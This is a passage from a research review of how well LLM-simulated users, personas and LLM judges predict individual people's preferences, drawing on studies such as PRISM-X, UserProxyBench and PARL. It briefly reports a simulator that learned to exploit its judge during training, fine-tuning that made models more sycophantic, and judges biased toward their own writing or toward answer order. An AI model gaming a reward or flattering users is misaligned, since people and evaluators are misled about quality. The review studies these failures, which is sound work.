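To test the method, Ryan and colleagues used choices made by 854 real users, 131 from Chatbot Arena and 723 from PRISM. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. The researchers kept only users with at least five comparisons, questions that seemed open to personal taste, and pairs of answers on which five LLM judges disagreed. These filters make the task unusually hard. The table shows how often a judge based on Llama 3.3 70B predicted the user's choice when given different information about the user.

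| Information given to the judge | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.69% | 54.35% |
| Demographics | not available | 53.89% |
| Running notes from past conversations | 57.57% | 54.20% |
| Persona alone | 53.70% | 53.84% |
| Selected past choices alone | 61.97% | 57.76% |
| Persona and selected past choices | 61.97% | 56.99% |

The paper's headline gain of 4.4% on Chatbot Arena matches the gap between 61.97% and the 57.57% scored by the judge with running notes. The persona contributed none of this gain. The judge reached 61.97% with past choices alone, and did worse with the persona alone than with no information, although the margin of error on Chatbot Arena is about four points either way. Summarising the choices as a persona seems to lose details that the judge can use. The persona was more useful to a smaller model. An 8-billion-parameter judge improved from 53.70% to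 59.15% with only a persona, written using the larger model's instructions, and to 61.62% when it also had past choices.

Ryan and colleagues also compared the personas with what PRISM users had written about themselves. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether a persona and a statement were a strong match. For personas written by the 70-billion-parameter model, it accepted 56.1% of the true pairs, but also 46–47% of the random ones. The personas do contain some information about the individual, but nearly half also matched a stranger's statement. A persona that mentions accuracy and clear structure suits most chatbot users, and such themes were common. When the researchers sorted the Chatbot Arena personas into overlapping groups by theme, 93 fell under analytical depth, 82 under structured information and 73 under accuracy and precision, but only eight under humour and playfulness.

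### Training a simulator to pass as the user

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a user's next message. Rewarding the model for matching the user's real message would penalize other messages the user could plausibly have written. Suppose a chatbot has given someone a recipe, and she asks whether she can freeze the leftovers. A simulated message asking what to use instead of butter could be just as typical of her, but it would score low because its content is different.

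Wang and colleagues base their reward on the Turing test, in which a machine passes if an evaluator can't tell it from a human. An LLM judge sees the user's earlier messages, the conversation so far and two possible next messages, one real and one simulated. It gives a score s from 1 (the real one is clearly the user's) to 7 (the simulated one is). The reward is

reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

If the judge can't tell the two apart and gives a 4, the reward is 0.5. The reward stops rising at a score of 5, where it is 0.67. In early experiments without this cap, the simulator learned to exploit the judge by writing messages that seemed more human than the real ones.

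The simulator is a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Wang and colleagues first trained it to reproduce real messages, then trained separate copies with the Turing reward and with a similarity reward. For the similarity reward, a judge scores how much of the real message's content the simulated one covers. They did this for PRISM conversations and Reddit discussions. To compare the results, they recruited 360 people, who read a user's earlier messages and picked which of two new messages the user had written. The table shows how often they picked the simulated message.

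| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing real messages only | 49% | 41% |
| Similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

The Turing reward beat the similarity reward by a statistically significant margin on chat, but the two were level on Reddit. The 57% is higher than the 50% a perfect imitation should get, because people who can't tell real from simulated messages will pick the simulated one half the time. The simulator may have learned how people expect a chatbot user to sound, which isn't quite the same as learning how this user sounds.

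A simulator can also learn to write convincingly like a user from her old messages without predicting which of two answers she would choose. Someone who types short messages in lower case may still want long, careful answers. A simulator can earn the Turing reward with anything the user could plausibly have said, but a reward model has to predict what she would actually prefer. "The second one, it gets to the point" and "the first one, it explains more" could both be believable messages from her, but at most one of them gives her true preference.

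The experiments offer slight evidence of this gap. When Wang and colleagues gave the simulator only a persona, without the user's earlier messages, it scored about as well on human-likeness but worse on matching the content of the user's messages. They conclude that a simulator can do well on one measure without doing well on the other. They evaluated only the messages the simulator wrote, and never had it choose between answers on a user's behalf.

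Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Mirroring Users*, train a simulator on choices instead. Given a person's profile, their history and a list of items, such as films, books or news stories, it learns to pick the item that the person picked. In a first experiment, training a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,024 choices clearly improved its accuracy on new ones, although larger models without this training still did better on news. Because recorded choices come without reasons, the full method uses language models to write out a possible decision process, starting with what prompted the decision, then covering the relevant features of the items, and ending with an evaluation of the options. Wei and colleagues train the small model only on examples in which this process leads to the user's real choice.

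Most public datasets of this kind record what a person chose but not what else was on the screen. Wei and colleagues fill in the missing alternatives with random items and items a recommendation system might have offered. The simulator therefore learns to distinguish chosen items from items the person may never have seen but might have liked. Comparisons between two chatbot answers don't have this problem, since the user saw both.

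### What a persona leaves open

A short persona can specify only a few of a person's preferences, however the simulator uses it. Suppose users differ on twenty independent yes-or-no preferences, such as whether they like analogies, bullet points or follow-up questions. There are then about a million possible users (2²⁰). A persona that specifies five preferences still leaves 32,768 possibilities (2¹⁵), and the model has to fill in the other fifteen from its general idea of such a person. In reality preferences are correlated to some extent, so knowing a few can make others easier to guess, but how much easier has to be measured.

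Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, made an early estimate of how much raters' characteristics explain the variation in their ratings. They used ten sets of ratings in which different people had judged the same texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. In a regression, the raters' characteristics, mostly demographics with some attitudes and habits, explained 0.5% to 10.6% of the variation. By comparison, similar information explained 71.9% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. Between a quarter and 70% of the variation in the ratings came from neither the raters' recorded characteristics nor the text.

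The regression assumes simple linear effects, so a more flexible method might get more out of the same information, but the language models of the time got less. On a set of survey questions, the best model captured 81% of what the regression could explain. When the regression explained less than 10%, as it does for most of the rating tasks, the models' predictions often captured almost nothing.

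Hu and Collier suggested collecting more detailed information about people. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) measured how much that helps. They first split each survey answer into the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from it. Some of the deviation is noise that changes from week to week. The stable remainder is a general tendency to answer high or low plus a taste specific to the question. Suppose the average answer is 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, and one woman answers 80, then 76 when asked again. Her stable deviation is roughly 18. If she answers most questions about 3 points above average, 3 of the 18 points come from her general tendency and the other 15 from her view of this question.

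In a survey that asked about 2,000 Americans the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart, tastes specific to the question made up 54.8% of the variation in deviations, noise 38.8%, and general tendencies only 6.4%. A persona describes the person in general, so it is most informative about general tendencies, the smallest part. A language model with detailed personas recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only about a tenth of the specific tastes.

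Longer personas helped a little. In a second collection of studies with people from the same pool, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.10% of the variation in deviations with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographics, and 4.44% with the full record of a person's earlier survey answers. A regression on the same records explained 9.00%, so GPT-4.1 did not use all the information in the records, though the regression was also fitted to other people's answers to the question, which GPT-4.1 was not given.

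More detail can even make predictions worse. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, 2026) finds that personas with only age and gender predict behaviour better than elaborate customer profiles, and that simulated people become more alike as their descriptions get longer. These results may differ from those of Ahn and colleagues because they gave the model real people's own answers, whereas a customer profile describes a type of person.

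Two other recent papers make different but compatible claims about where personas work. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports the best results on questions that most people answer alike, and for people with common patterns of answers. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that personas help most on questions where answers vary widely. The first claim is about accuracy and the second about improvement. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, a model can be right without knowing anything about the person, so a persona has little to add. For personal rewards the improvement matters more, since a general rubric already covers the preferences everyone shares.

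Training on human answers didn't solve the problem for Ahn and colleagues either. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers made the simulated population more realistic, with predictions showing 93% of the person-to-person spread in real answers instead of 63%. But the predictions became less accurate for individuals, recovering only 1.71 percentage points of the variation in specific tastes, down from 4.31.

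The personas did much better when their content was relevant to the question. On ten questions about support for government policies, the model recovered specific tastes that accounted for 13.4 points of the variation, compared with 0.4 points on 29 questions about other topics. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the specific tastes overall, compared with the model's 10%. Judgements of chatbot answers may not follow the same pattern as these survey answers. If they do, a record of how someone judged similar answers should help a simulated user far more than a longer description of who they are.

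## Do simulated users judge like the people they imitate?

A fair test of a simulated user compares its accuracy with the person's self-consistency, which is how often they make the same choice when asked again. People change their minds, and they choose almost at random when two answers are nearly equal. No simulator can predict that part of their behaviour, so whether predicting 65% of a person's choices is a good result depends on how consistent that person is.

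### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose someone chooses between two answers, then faces the same choice later without remembering the first one. Each time, they pick their usual favourite with probability p. The two choices match if both are the favourite or both are the other answer, so

self-consistency = p² + (1 − p)²

If a person repeats 75% of their choices, p, the chance that they pick their usual favourite, is about 0.854. A simulator that always picks that favourite is then right about 85.4% of the time, and no simulator can do better. A simulator that is right 65% of the time is 15 points above the 50% expected from guessing, which is about 42% of the 35.4-point gap between guessing and the ceiling.

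This calculation assumes that the person is equally consistent about every pair of answers. If they always repeat their choice on half the pairs and choose at random on the other half, they still repeat 75% of their choices, but the ceiling falls to 75% and the simulator has covered 60% of the range. A self-consistency of 75% therefore puts the ceiling between 75% and 85%. People may also repeat an earlier choice only because they remember it, which makes the ceiling look higher than it is.

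A simpler correction divides the simulator's accuracy by the accuracy of people's own repeated answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a study based on a survey of 2,058 Americans. The study tested digital twins, which are language models set up to answer as particular people. Their accuracy was about 0.72, or 0.88 after this correction. But Ahn and colleagues, who counted only how people differ from the average answer, found that the twins in the same survey captured about 9% of the differences that were stable enough to predict.

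The two figures are compatible because a twin can score well just by predicting how people in general answer. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everybody was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. They also reviewed 52 papers that used such predictions. Only six compared them with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six used the average answer as a baseline. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where many models had low average error but their predictions stayed close to typical scores. In addition to a ceiling, a test of a simulated user therefore needs a lower reference point, which is the score of a predictor that uses no information about the person.

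### What people preferred in a blind test

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested simulated users against real people's preferences between chatbots. In September 2025 they re-recruited 530 participants, born in 52 countries, who had rated chatbot answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with Meta's standard training.
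- The pooled model was the same one, fine-tuned on the preferences of all PRISM participants together.
- The personal model had the same fine-tuning data, plus a learned vector for each participant.
- The prompted model was a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt. The description contained either demographics alone or demographics with a summary of the participant's earlier conversations and ratings.

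Participants completed four rounds. In one they could talk about anything, and in the others they talked about their values, a controversial subject or their emotional wellbeing. They sent one opening message to all four models and picked the best reply. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100.

| Model | Picked as best first reply | Final rating compared with the base model |
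|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Fine-tuning on preferences beat prompting, but fine-tuning on one person's preferences worked only slightly better than fine-tuning on everyone's. The personal model led the pooled model by only 1.5 points out of 100, and their final rankings did not differ significantly. Compared with the base model, the odds of being ranked first were 1.7 times as high for the personal model, 1.6 times for the pooled model and 0.8 times for the prompted model.

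Reply length partly explains why prompting did worse. The prompted models' first replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 355 for the fine-tuned models, and every extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being picked by 1.57. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, prompting no longer did significantly worse than the base model in choices and rankings. The personal model still did significantly better than the base model. Kirk and colleagues also caution that prompting probably works better with larger, more recent models than the ones they used.

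Fine-tuning made the models more sycophantic (quicker to flatter and agree) by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and participants tended to reward this. In a survey afterwards, participants rated the acceptability of methods that ask people for their preferences at 74.2 out of 100 on average, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer them.

### GPT-4o in the participants' place

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Each persona contained the participant's demographics, a description of their values and a statement of what they wanted from an AI system. The statements were two years old, but 92% of participants agreed that theirs still reflected their preferences.

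GPT-4o ranked the models in two main conditions. In the transcript condition, it read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models as that person. In the conversation condition, it received only the topic, held its own conversations with the four models and ranked them.

The conversation condition is closer to how developers use simulated users, but it mixes two sources of error. The simulated user may judge differently from the person, or it may say different things and so get different answers to judge. In the second case, even a simulator with exactly the person's taste might rank the models differently. The transcript condition tests judgement more cleanly, but participants chose how much to say to each model, so a transcript may give the simulator hints about which one they liked.

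The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ. Four models form six pairs. τ is the difference between the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and the number they put in opposite orders, divided by six. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random ones average 0. The table covers 1,855 rounds by 497 participants and excludes rounds in which a model failed to respond properly.

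| Source of the ranking | Kendall's τ | Favourite model correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o reading the participant's transcripts | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

In the transcript condition, GPT-4o ordered about 61% of pairs as the participant did, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy at naming the participant's favourite was about a third of the way from guessing to self-consistency in the transcript condition, and about a sixth of the way in the conversation condition.

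The self-consistency figure of 68.8% has two flaws as a ceiling on prediction accuracy. It may be too high because it compares a participant's ratings with the ranking they gave in the same round, and people would probably agree with themselves less after a month. But comparing two noisy reports also lowers the figure, because a perfect predictor of someone's usual favourite would match either report more often than the reports match each other. If the two reports were independent, and people who departed from their favourite picked evenly among the other three models, the ceiling would be about 82%. GPT-4o would then have covered 26% of the range in the transcript condition and 13% in the conversation condition.

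The lower reference point is a predictor that names the personal model for everybody. The odds given earlier imply that participants ranked that model first in about a third of rounds, so this predictor would be right about 33% of the time. GPT-4o was right slightly less often after its own conversations, at 32.3%. The baseline has an advantage because GPT-4o didn't know which model was which. Still, GPT-4o did no better than a predictor could without any information about the participant.

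These results apply to a simulator that works from a persona. PRISM also contains each participant's earlier ratings, but GPT-4o was not given them when it simulated the participants. Past judgements and spoken reasons helped in He and colleagues' experiments, so a simulator with the full user record might have done better.

### Why the averages still came out right

The simulation worked well for comparing whole systems. Kirk and colleagues estimated the overall strength of each of the four models, first from the human rankings and then from the simulated ones. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.98 in the conversation condition and 0.99 in the transcript condition. A correlation across four models is easy to inflate, but the simulated users who held their own conversations also put all four models in the same order as the humans did. Those who read the transcripts swapped only the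 top two, which were nearly tied.

A simulator can get the averages right while misjudging individuals, because averages don't show who preferred what. In the human rankings, the four models took roughly 33%, 31%, 20% and 16% of first places. Randomly shuffling favourites among the participants would leave these shares unchanged, but a person's assigned favourite would match their real one only about 27% of the time.

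GPT-4o did better than this, partly because its judgments reflect many of people's general preferences. Humans and simulated users both tended to favour longer, more specific and more sycophantic answers, to about the same degree. A judge with only these general preferences could rank the four models sensibly without knowing anything about individual users.

Some of GPT-4o's errors also cancelled out. In the conversation condition, it ranked the first model in its prompt as the best in 44.9% of rounds and the last one in only 7.2%, although the prompt told it to ignore the order. In the transcript condition, the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%. Humans slightly preferred the model on the far right of the screen, which they ranked best in 28.6% of rounds. Because the order was random, each model gained about as much from its position as it lost over 1,855 rounds, but the order could still decide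 the winner of a single round. A developer who needs one person's verdict can reduce this error by asking the simulated user several times with the answers in different orders.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) calculates how much a simulator with accurate averages can help if it predicts individuals poorly. Suppose researchers combine a few real answers with many simulated ones. If the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's is ρ, the twins can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most ρ². A correlation of 0.1 gives a reduction of at most 1%, so a survey that needs 1,000 respondents would still need about 990. In most of the paper's experiments, the twins' answers carried very little information about individuals, even where the average effects looked plausible. In one experiment, the twins had the highest correlation with individual respondents,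 0.26, but their average effect pointed in the wrong direction.

A personal rubric depends on simulating the individual accurately, and some people are harder to simulate than others. He et al. found that annotators were harder to simulate if they often reported no preference or often disagreed with the consensus. Those who often disagree with the consensus are also the people who would gain most from a personal rubric.

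### Conversations that people don't have

In the conversation condition, GPT-4o's simulated users also raised different topics from real users. Kirk and colleagues grouped the users' messages by topic and found that simulated users favoured familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work. Only humans raised abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict, UK immigration or news too recent to be in GPT-4o's training data. Simulated users were far more alike than real ones in every type of conversation, and the gap was widest for emotional wellbeing, where the human conversations varied most.

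Their manner was different too. The researchers had another model, GPT-5.4, score the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits.

| Trait of the user's messages | Humans | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Sycophancy | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the chatbot as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating the persona's wording | 1.36 | 3.62 |

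These differences made the chatbots' answers to simulated users more sycophantic, more specific and more opinionated than their answers to humans. When a human became more sycophantic, the chatbot tended to become more sycophantic in its next turn, but when a simulated user did, the chatbot tended to become less so. A policy trained with such simulated users would learn from conversations that real users seldom have.

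But differences in topic don't explain most of the inaccuracy. In a third condition, GPT-4o began with the participant's real opening message and then continued the conversation itself. It still named the participant's favourite model only about 32% of the time.

Wang and colleagues trained a simulator to pass as a user and measured its success by how often outsiders mistook its messages for the user's own. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) shows that the choice of evaluator matters. When strangers chose between a person's real responses and simulated ones, they picked some of the simulated responses more often than the real ones, while people who knew the person picked the real responses most often. The study had only five strangers and seven acquaintances, but it tentatively suggests that a simulator can sound human without sounding like the person it imitates.

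### Newer simulators

Models newer than GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, may make better simulated users, but on survey questions a newer model alone has not helped. In the study by Ahn and colleagues, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models explained between 2.19% and 3.44% of the variation in how people differ from the average answer, less than GPT-4.1 did. No comparable figures exist for newer models in the PRISM-X experiment.

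*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tests whether seven simulators, most of them newer than GPT-4o, follow instructions. The simulators play customers who contact an airline, a shop, a bank or a phone company, with private instructions about who they are, what they know and what they want. Jain and Sandhu state that the benchmark does not measure human realism, so it can't show whether a simulator shares anyone's taste. But a simulator that ignores explicit instructions is unlikely to be reliable about preferences it has to infer.

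Each task has about six criteria, and a conversation counts as faithful only if the simulator meets all of them. This standard is strict enough that a simulator meeting each criterion 97% of the time would be faithful in about 84% of conversations, if its failures were independent. The best simulator, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was faithful in 86.4% of conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 77.8%, and GPT-5.4-mini came last with 59.9%, well below the older GPT-4.1-mini at 75.2%.

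The most common failure was giving information before the agent (the AI system handling the request) had asked for it. One simulated customer opened the conversation with a name and phone number, although the instructions said to wait for questions. The agent can still complete the task when this happens, and in 24.4% of the conversations where it succeeded, the simulated customer had broken at least one instruction. When customers gave too much information, successful agents made about one fewer tool call on average, because they had less to find out.

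Simulated users in personalization research may fail in the same way. For example, if the simulated user in PrefDisco volunteers its preferences, the model will appear better at asking questions than it is.

The agent's score also depended on which model played the customer. Jain and Sandhu used GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout, and its average task score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 across simulators. The agent could score well even when the simulator often failed to follow its instructions. In the phone company tasks, the agent scored 0.947 with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed its instructions in 47% of conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 74%.

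### One model in every role

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the criteria for UserProxyBench and decided whether the simulators had met them, though a second model reviewed the criteria. Jain and Sandhu acknowledge this as a limitation. For the phone company tasks, they could compare Claude's verdicts with a log of what the simulated customer had done. In 54 of 658 conversations, the customer did not take a required action, and in 23 of those 54, Claude still passed the customer on every criterion.

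The problem is worse when one model writes the persona, the rubric and the verdict. Suppose a model associates retired gardeners with a liking for gardening metaphors. It writes a rubric that rewards these metaphors, chooses responses that contain them when it simulates the user, and scores those responses highly when it acts as the judge. The three steps agree, but if only 60% of retired gardeners enjoy these metaphors, the rubric is wrong for the other 40%. Agreement between the steps can't reveal this error because they all rely on the same association, which makes the validation circular.

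Fixed rubrics make the scoring more stable but don't remove this problem. *COPE* (2026), a method for personalizing a model from occasional feedback, uses simulated users who ask prepared questions and check the answers against prepared rubrics. Its developers inspected the questions and rubrics by hand, and the simulated users can't invent new preferences. The test can therefore show whether a method recovers a hidden profile, but not whether a real person with that profile would like the answers. The developers leave validation with real users to future work.

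Repeating the test with the same model doesn't help either, since a model can be consistently wrong. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that models are sometimes inconsistent as well, and that their stated preferences can depend on the form of the question. The paper notes that humans are inconsistent too, so designers should check whether a model is less consistent than the people it stands in for.

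A shared model can also carry knowledge from one role into another. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) studies personas who rate items they should know nothing about. The model playing the persona may have information about a film, for example, that affects the rating. Asking the persona whether it knows the film is circular, because the same simulation produces the answer. The paper instead compares the persona's rating of the real item with its rating of an invented one that the model can't recognise. If the persona knew nothing about either item, the real one's reputation should not affect the rating.

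Judges may also favour their own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that this happens even when judges mark answers against a rubric, and that the bias is stronger when they recognise an answer as their own. Scoring criteria separately therefore doesn't make it safe for the same model to write and mark the answers.

One remedy is to divide the work. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), one role creates the persona, another plays the user, and three judges from different labs annotate the conversation. The judges see which kinds of preference the persona has, but not their current values, and a program computes the correct values from the original plan. This prevents one role from copying another's answers. But the models can still agree on a wrong answer if they all make the same error about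 people.

### LLM judges and personalized answers

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found evidence that models do share such mistakes. They had three people and five language models decide whether facts about a user should affect the answer to a question. Although the models came from five developers, they agreed more with one another (average Cohen's kappa of 0.597) than with the people (0.300). Average agreement between people was 0.426. The people considered about 20% of the facts relevant, while the models considered 40–60% relevant. In one example, a small model judged a user's creativity relevant to a basic explanation of musical modes and scales. A jury of different models could therefore reach a confident majority for personalization that people would find pointless.

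The facts themselves were often unreliable. A language model had extracted them from real conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and from synthetic conversations in three benchmarks. Human annotators found problems with the facts from real conversations more often, by 22 percentage points. The most common mistake was overgeneralization, such as concluding from one request for a translation that the user was learning French. A benchmark built from synthetic conversations can miss this weakness, because invented users state their traits more clearly than real ones do. In a small trial, the share of facts that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90% when a small classifier trained on the human judgements flagged doubtful facts for revision.

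Finally, the models wrote one generic and one personalized answer to each question, using only facts that most of the annotators had considered relevant. People judged the personalized answer equal to or worse than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. On a scale where 3 means no preference and 5 means a strong preference for the personalized answer, the average human rating was 3.18, and every LLM judge rated the personalized answers more favorably than people did.

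| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.18 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.376 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.362 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.182 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.111 |

Llama, an open model, has the highest correlation with people's judgments in Zhang and colleagues' results, although they write that proprietary judges matched people better than open ones did. Llama also inflates its ratings the most. A judge can therefore rank answers about as well as other judges do and still greatly overstate the benefit of personalization.

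The correlations look low, but disagreement among the human annotators limits how high any judge's correlation is likely to be. The three annotators' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.325 with one another. A fourth annotator who agreed with them to the same degree would have a correlation of about 0.44 with their average. The best LLM judges, at 0.36 to 0.38, are not far below that, while Qwen and Gemma are much further below.

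The ratings are inflated partly because some judges reward visible signs of personalization, such as an opening that mentions the user's interest in machine learning before giving the usual answer. Human ratings hardly changed when an answer explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, but several open models rated such answers higher, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them lower. The models that mentioned such facts most often in their own answers also tended to reward them most as judges, with a correlation of 0.90 across only five models. If one model both writes and judges the answers, the kind of answer it tends to write can become the standard for good personalization. *APM* (2026), a benchmark for personal style, also found that a judge giving one overall score can reward answers that merely look personalized. Giving the judge a profile of the user reduced this bias but didn't remove it,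 so the benchmark scores each stylistic principle separately.

LLM judges can also overlook the opposite mistake, where an answer ignores something in the user's history that should have mattered. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), human annotators caught 34 of 36 such answers, while the best LLM judge with published results caught 23. Across the benchmark, the LLM judges described about a quarter of these answers as too personalized.

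*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Nine computer science graduate students read user profiles and chose the more personalized and useful of two answers. An LLM judge agreed with their majority choice in 90.14% of cases. This shows that a model and a group of outsiders can draw similar conclusions from the same profile. But these students were judging on behalf of other people, as were the students who checked the scores in *ProPerSim* and the three annotators in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

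## Learning a person's criteria from their own choices and writing

People who judge on a user's behalf can only say whether a criterion seems plausible for that user. A record of the user's own choices allows a stricter check. If a model guesses that a user likes short answers, the system can look up whether she picked the shorter answer when she had the choice, and drop the criterion if she didn't. SynthesizeMe checks its explanations of a user's choices this way. Four methods from 2026 (PARL, P-Check, P-GenRM and Palate) derive whole personal rubrics from what people chose, rated or wrote.

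A criterion can fit a user's record without being personal, though. "Gives correct information" fits nearly all of a user's choices and would fit nearly everyone else's too. A system that keeps every criterion that fits will fill the personal rubric with criteria for general quality, which the general rubric already covers. To find personal taste, the system has to compare the user with something, and the four methods make different comparisons.

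### Telling a person's writing from imitations

PARL, the method in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, learns from Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines. Its developers set three requirements for a personal rubric:

- It should be representative, covering the main preferences that show in the user's record.
- It should be consistent for the user, with criteria that hold across many of their texts.
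- It should be discriminating, so that the user's own text scores higher than good text from a language model.

An 8-billion-parameter model reads up to ten of the user's latest texts and proposes criteria, each about a single feature. A language model then checks every criterion against the same texts and drops any that too few texts meet. At the strictest setting, every text has to meet the criterion. A new text's score is the unweighted share of the remaining criteria that it meets, so a review that meets three out of four scores 0.75.

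The consistency check is weaker than it sounds, because the model had already read those texts when it proposed the criteria. The check also lets through anything that is true of nearly all writing. To make the criteria more discriminating, the developers train the model that proposes them. They hold back a recent text by each user and have five methods imitate it, ranging from a model with no information about the user to models trained on users' past texts. The reward depends on this product:

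Γ = σ(20 × gap₁) × σ(20 × gap₂) × … × σ(20 × gap₅)

Each gap is the score of the user's own text minus the score of one imitation. If the user's text scores 0.2 higher than every imitation, Γ is 0.91. If one of the five imitations ties with it, Γ falls to 0.46, and if all five tie, Γ is 0.03. The model therefore gets little credit for criteria that distinguish the user's text from only the weak imitations.

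The developers compared three versions of the reward. PARL-0 depends only on the score of the user's own text, PARL-B depends only on Γ, and PARL-A multiplies the two. They then counted how often a new text met every criterion in the user's rubric. The table shows how many percentage points the users' own texts were ahead of the best imitation.

| Reward | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | News headlines |
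|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| PARL-0 (own text only) | 0.0 | −3.1 | −0.1 |
| PARL-A (own text and Γ) | 2.6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| PARL-B (Γ only) | 0.3 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

PARL-0, which lacks the comparison, produced ten criteria per user on Amazon reviews, and practically every text met them regardless of its author. PARL-A kept about four per user. Of the users' own reviews, 93.1% met all of them, compared with 90.5% of the best imitations and 27.2% of the reviews by a model with no information about the user. Training also raised the share of Amazon reviewers for whom the method found valid criteria, from 49.1% with the untrained model to 99.3% with PARL-A.

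Longer rubrics gave worse results. When the developers changed the reward to increase with the number of criteria, the average rubric grew from 4.0 to 6.6 criteria, and the best imitation scored slightly higher than the users' own reviews.

PARL-A's rubrics thus easily distinguish a user's reviews from generic text, but barely distinguish them from the output of a model that has learned to write like Amazon reviewers. The rubrics may partly be detecting human writing in general, because all the competing texts come from language models, mostly from the same five methods that supplied the training imitations. A criterion such as "ends without a summary" might earn a high reward by separating most human reviewers from most models, without describing what is distinctive about this reviewer. Scoring each review with another reviewer's rubric would show how much of the result is specific to the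 individual, but the main experiments compare users only with models.

PARL still did better than a language model asked to score texts directly. The developers gave a 235-billion-parameter judge the user's past texts and had it score new ones from 1 to 5. On Reddit posts, the judge scored generic text above the user's own, and on headlines its scores showed no clear pattern.

### From what people write to what they like

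Even a rubric that recognised a person's writing perfectly could be a poor guide to what they enjoy reading, because people write within limits of skill, time and purpose. Someone who quickly writes two-line reviews may look for detailed ones before buying a camera, and few people who make typos want to read them. A headline writer has to follow the publication's style. No user in PARL's experiments rated a text as a reader, so the results can't show how often people like to read the kind of text they write.

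The difference matters less when an assistant writes on the user's behalf. If it drafts a review for someone to post under their own name, it can reasonably aim for text the user could have written. All three of PARL's tasks are of this kind. An answer to the user's question is different because the user only has to read it. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* acknowledges that its rubrics are a proxy and that only users can define their own preferences.

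### Weighing criteria against people with other tastes

Choices between answers avoid this problem because they record what people preferred as readers. *P-CHECK* (Seo and Lee, 2026) uses such choices to write a checklist for each user and question.

Seo and Lee first tested whether language models could find a user's criteria without special training. For 100 users, they gave four models the user's history, a question and two checklists, one justifying the answer the user had chosen and one justifying the answer the user had rejected. The models picked the right checklist barely more often than chance. But when given the right checklist, all four models predicted the user's choices more than 80% of the time. This second test favored the models, because the checklists came from the same user's choices between other answers to the same question. Still, the results suggest that models can apply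 personal criteria much better than they can infer them.

The user's choices alone don't separate taste from quality. A user may have rejected an answer because it was wrong, and a checklist based on that choice would then describe a general standard. P-Check deals with this by bringing in other users:

1. GPT-4o-mini summarises the user's general preferences from their past choices.
2. It reads this summary, a new question, and the answers the user chose and rejected. It then writes criteria that the chosen answer meets and the rejected one fails.
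3. The system looks for the three users whose preferences on this question differ most from the user's, and a language model writes an answer to suit each of them.
4. A judge scores the chosen answer, the rejected answer and the three new ones from 1 to 10 on every criterion.
5. The system gives more weight to criteria that set the chosen answer apart from the other four.

Suppose the question asks for a comparison of two phones, and the judge gives these scores:

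| Criterion | Chosen answer | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Gives accurate specifications | 9 | 9 |
| Compares the phones in short bullet points | 9 | 3 |
| Avoids subjective advice | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 27 | 17 |

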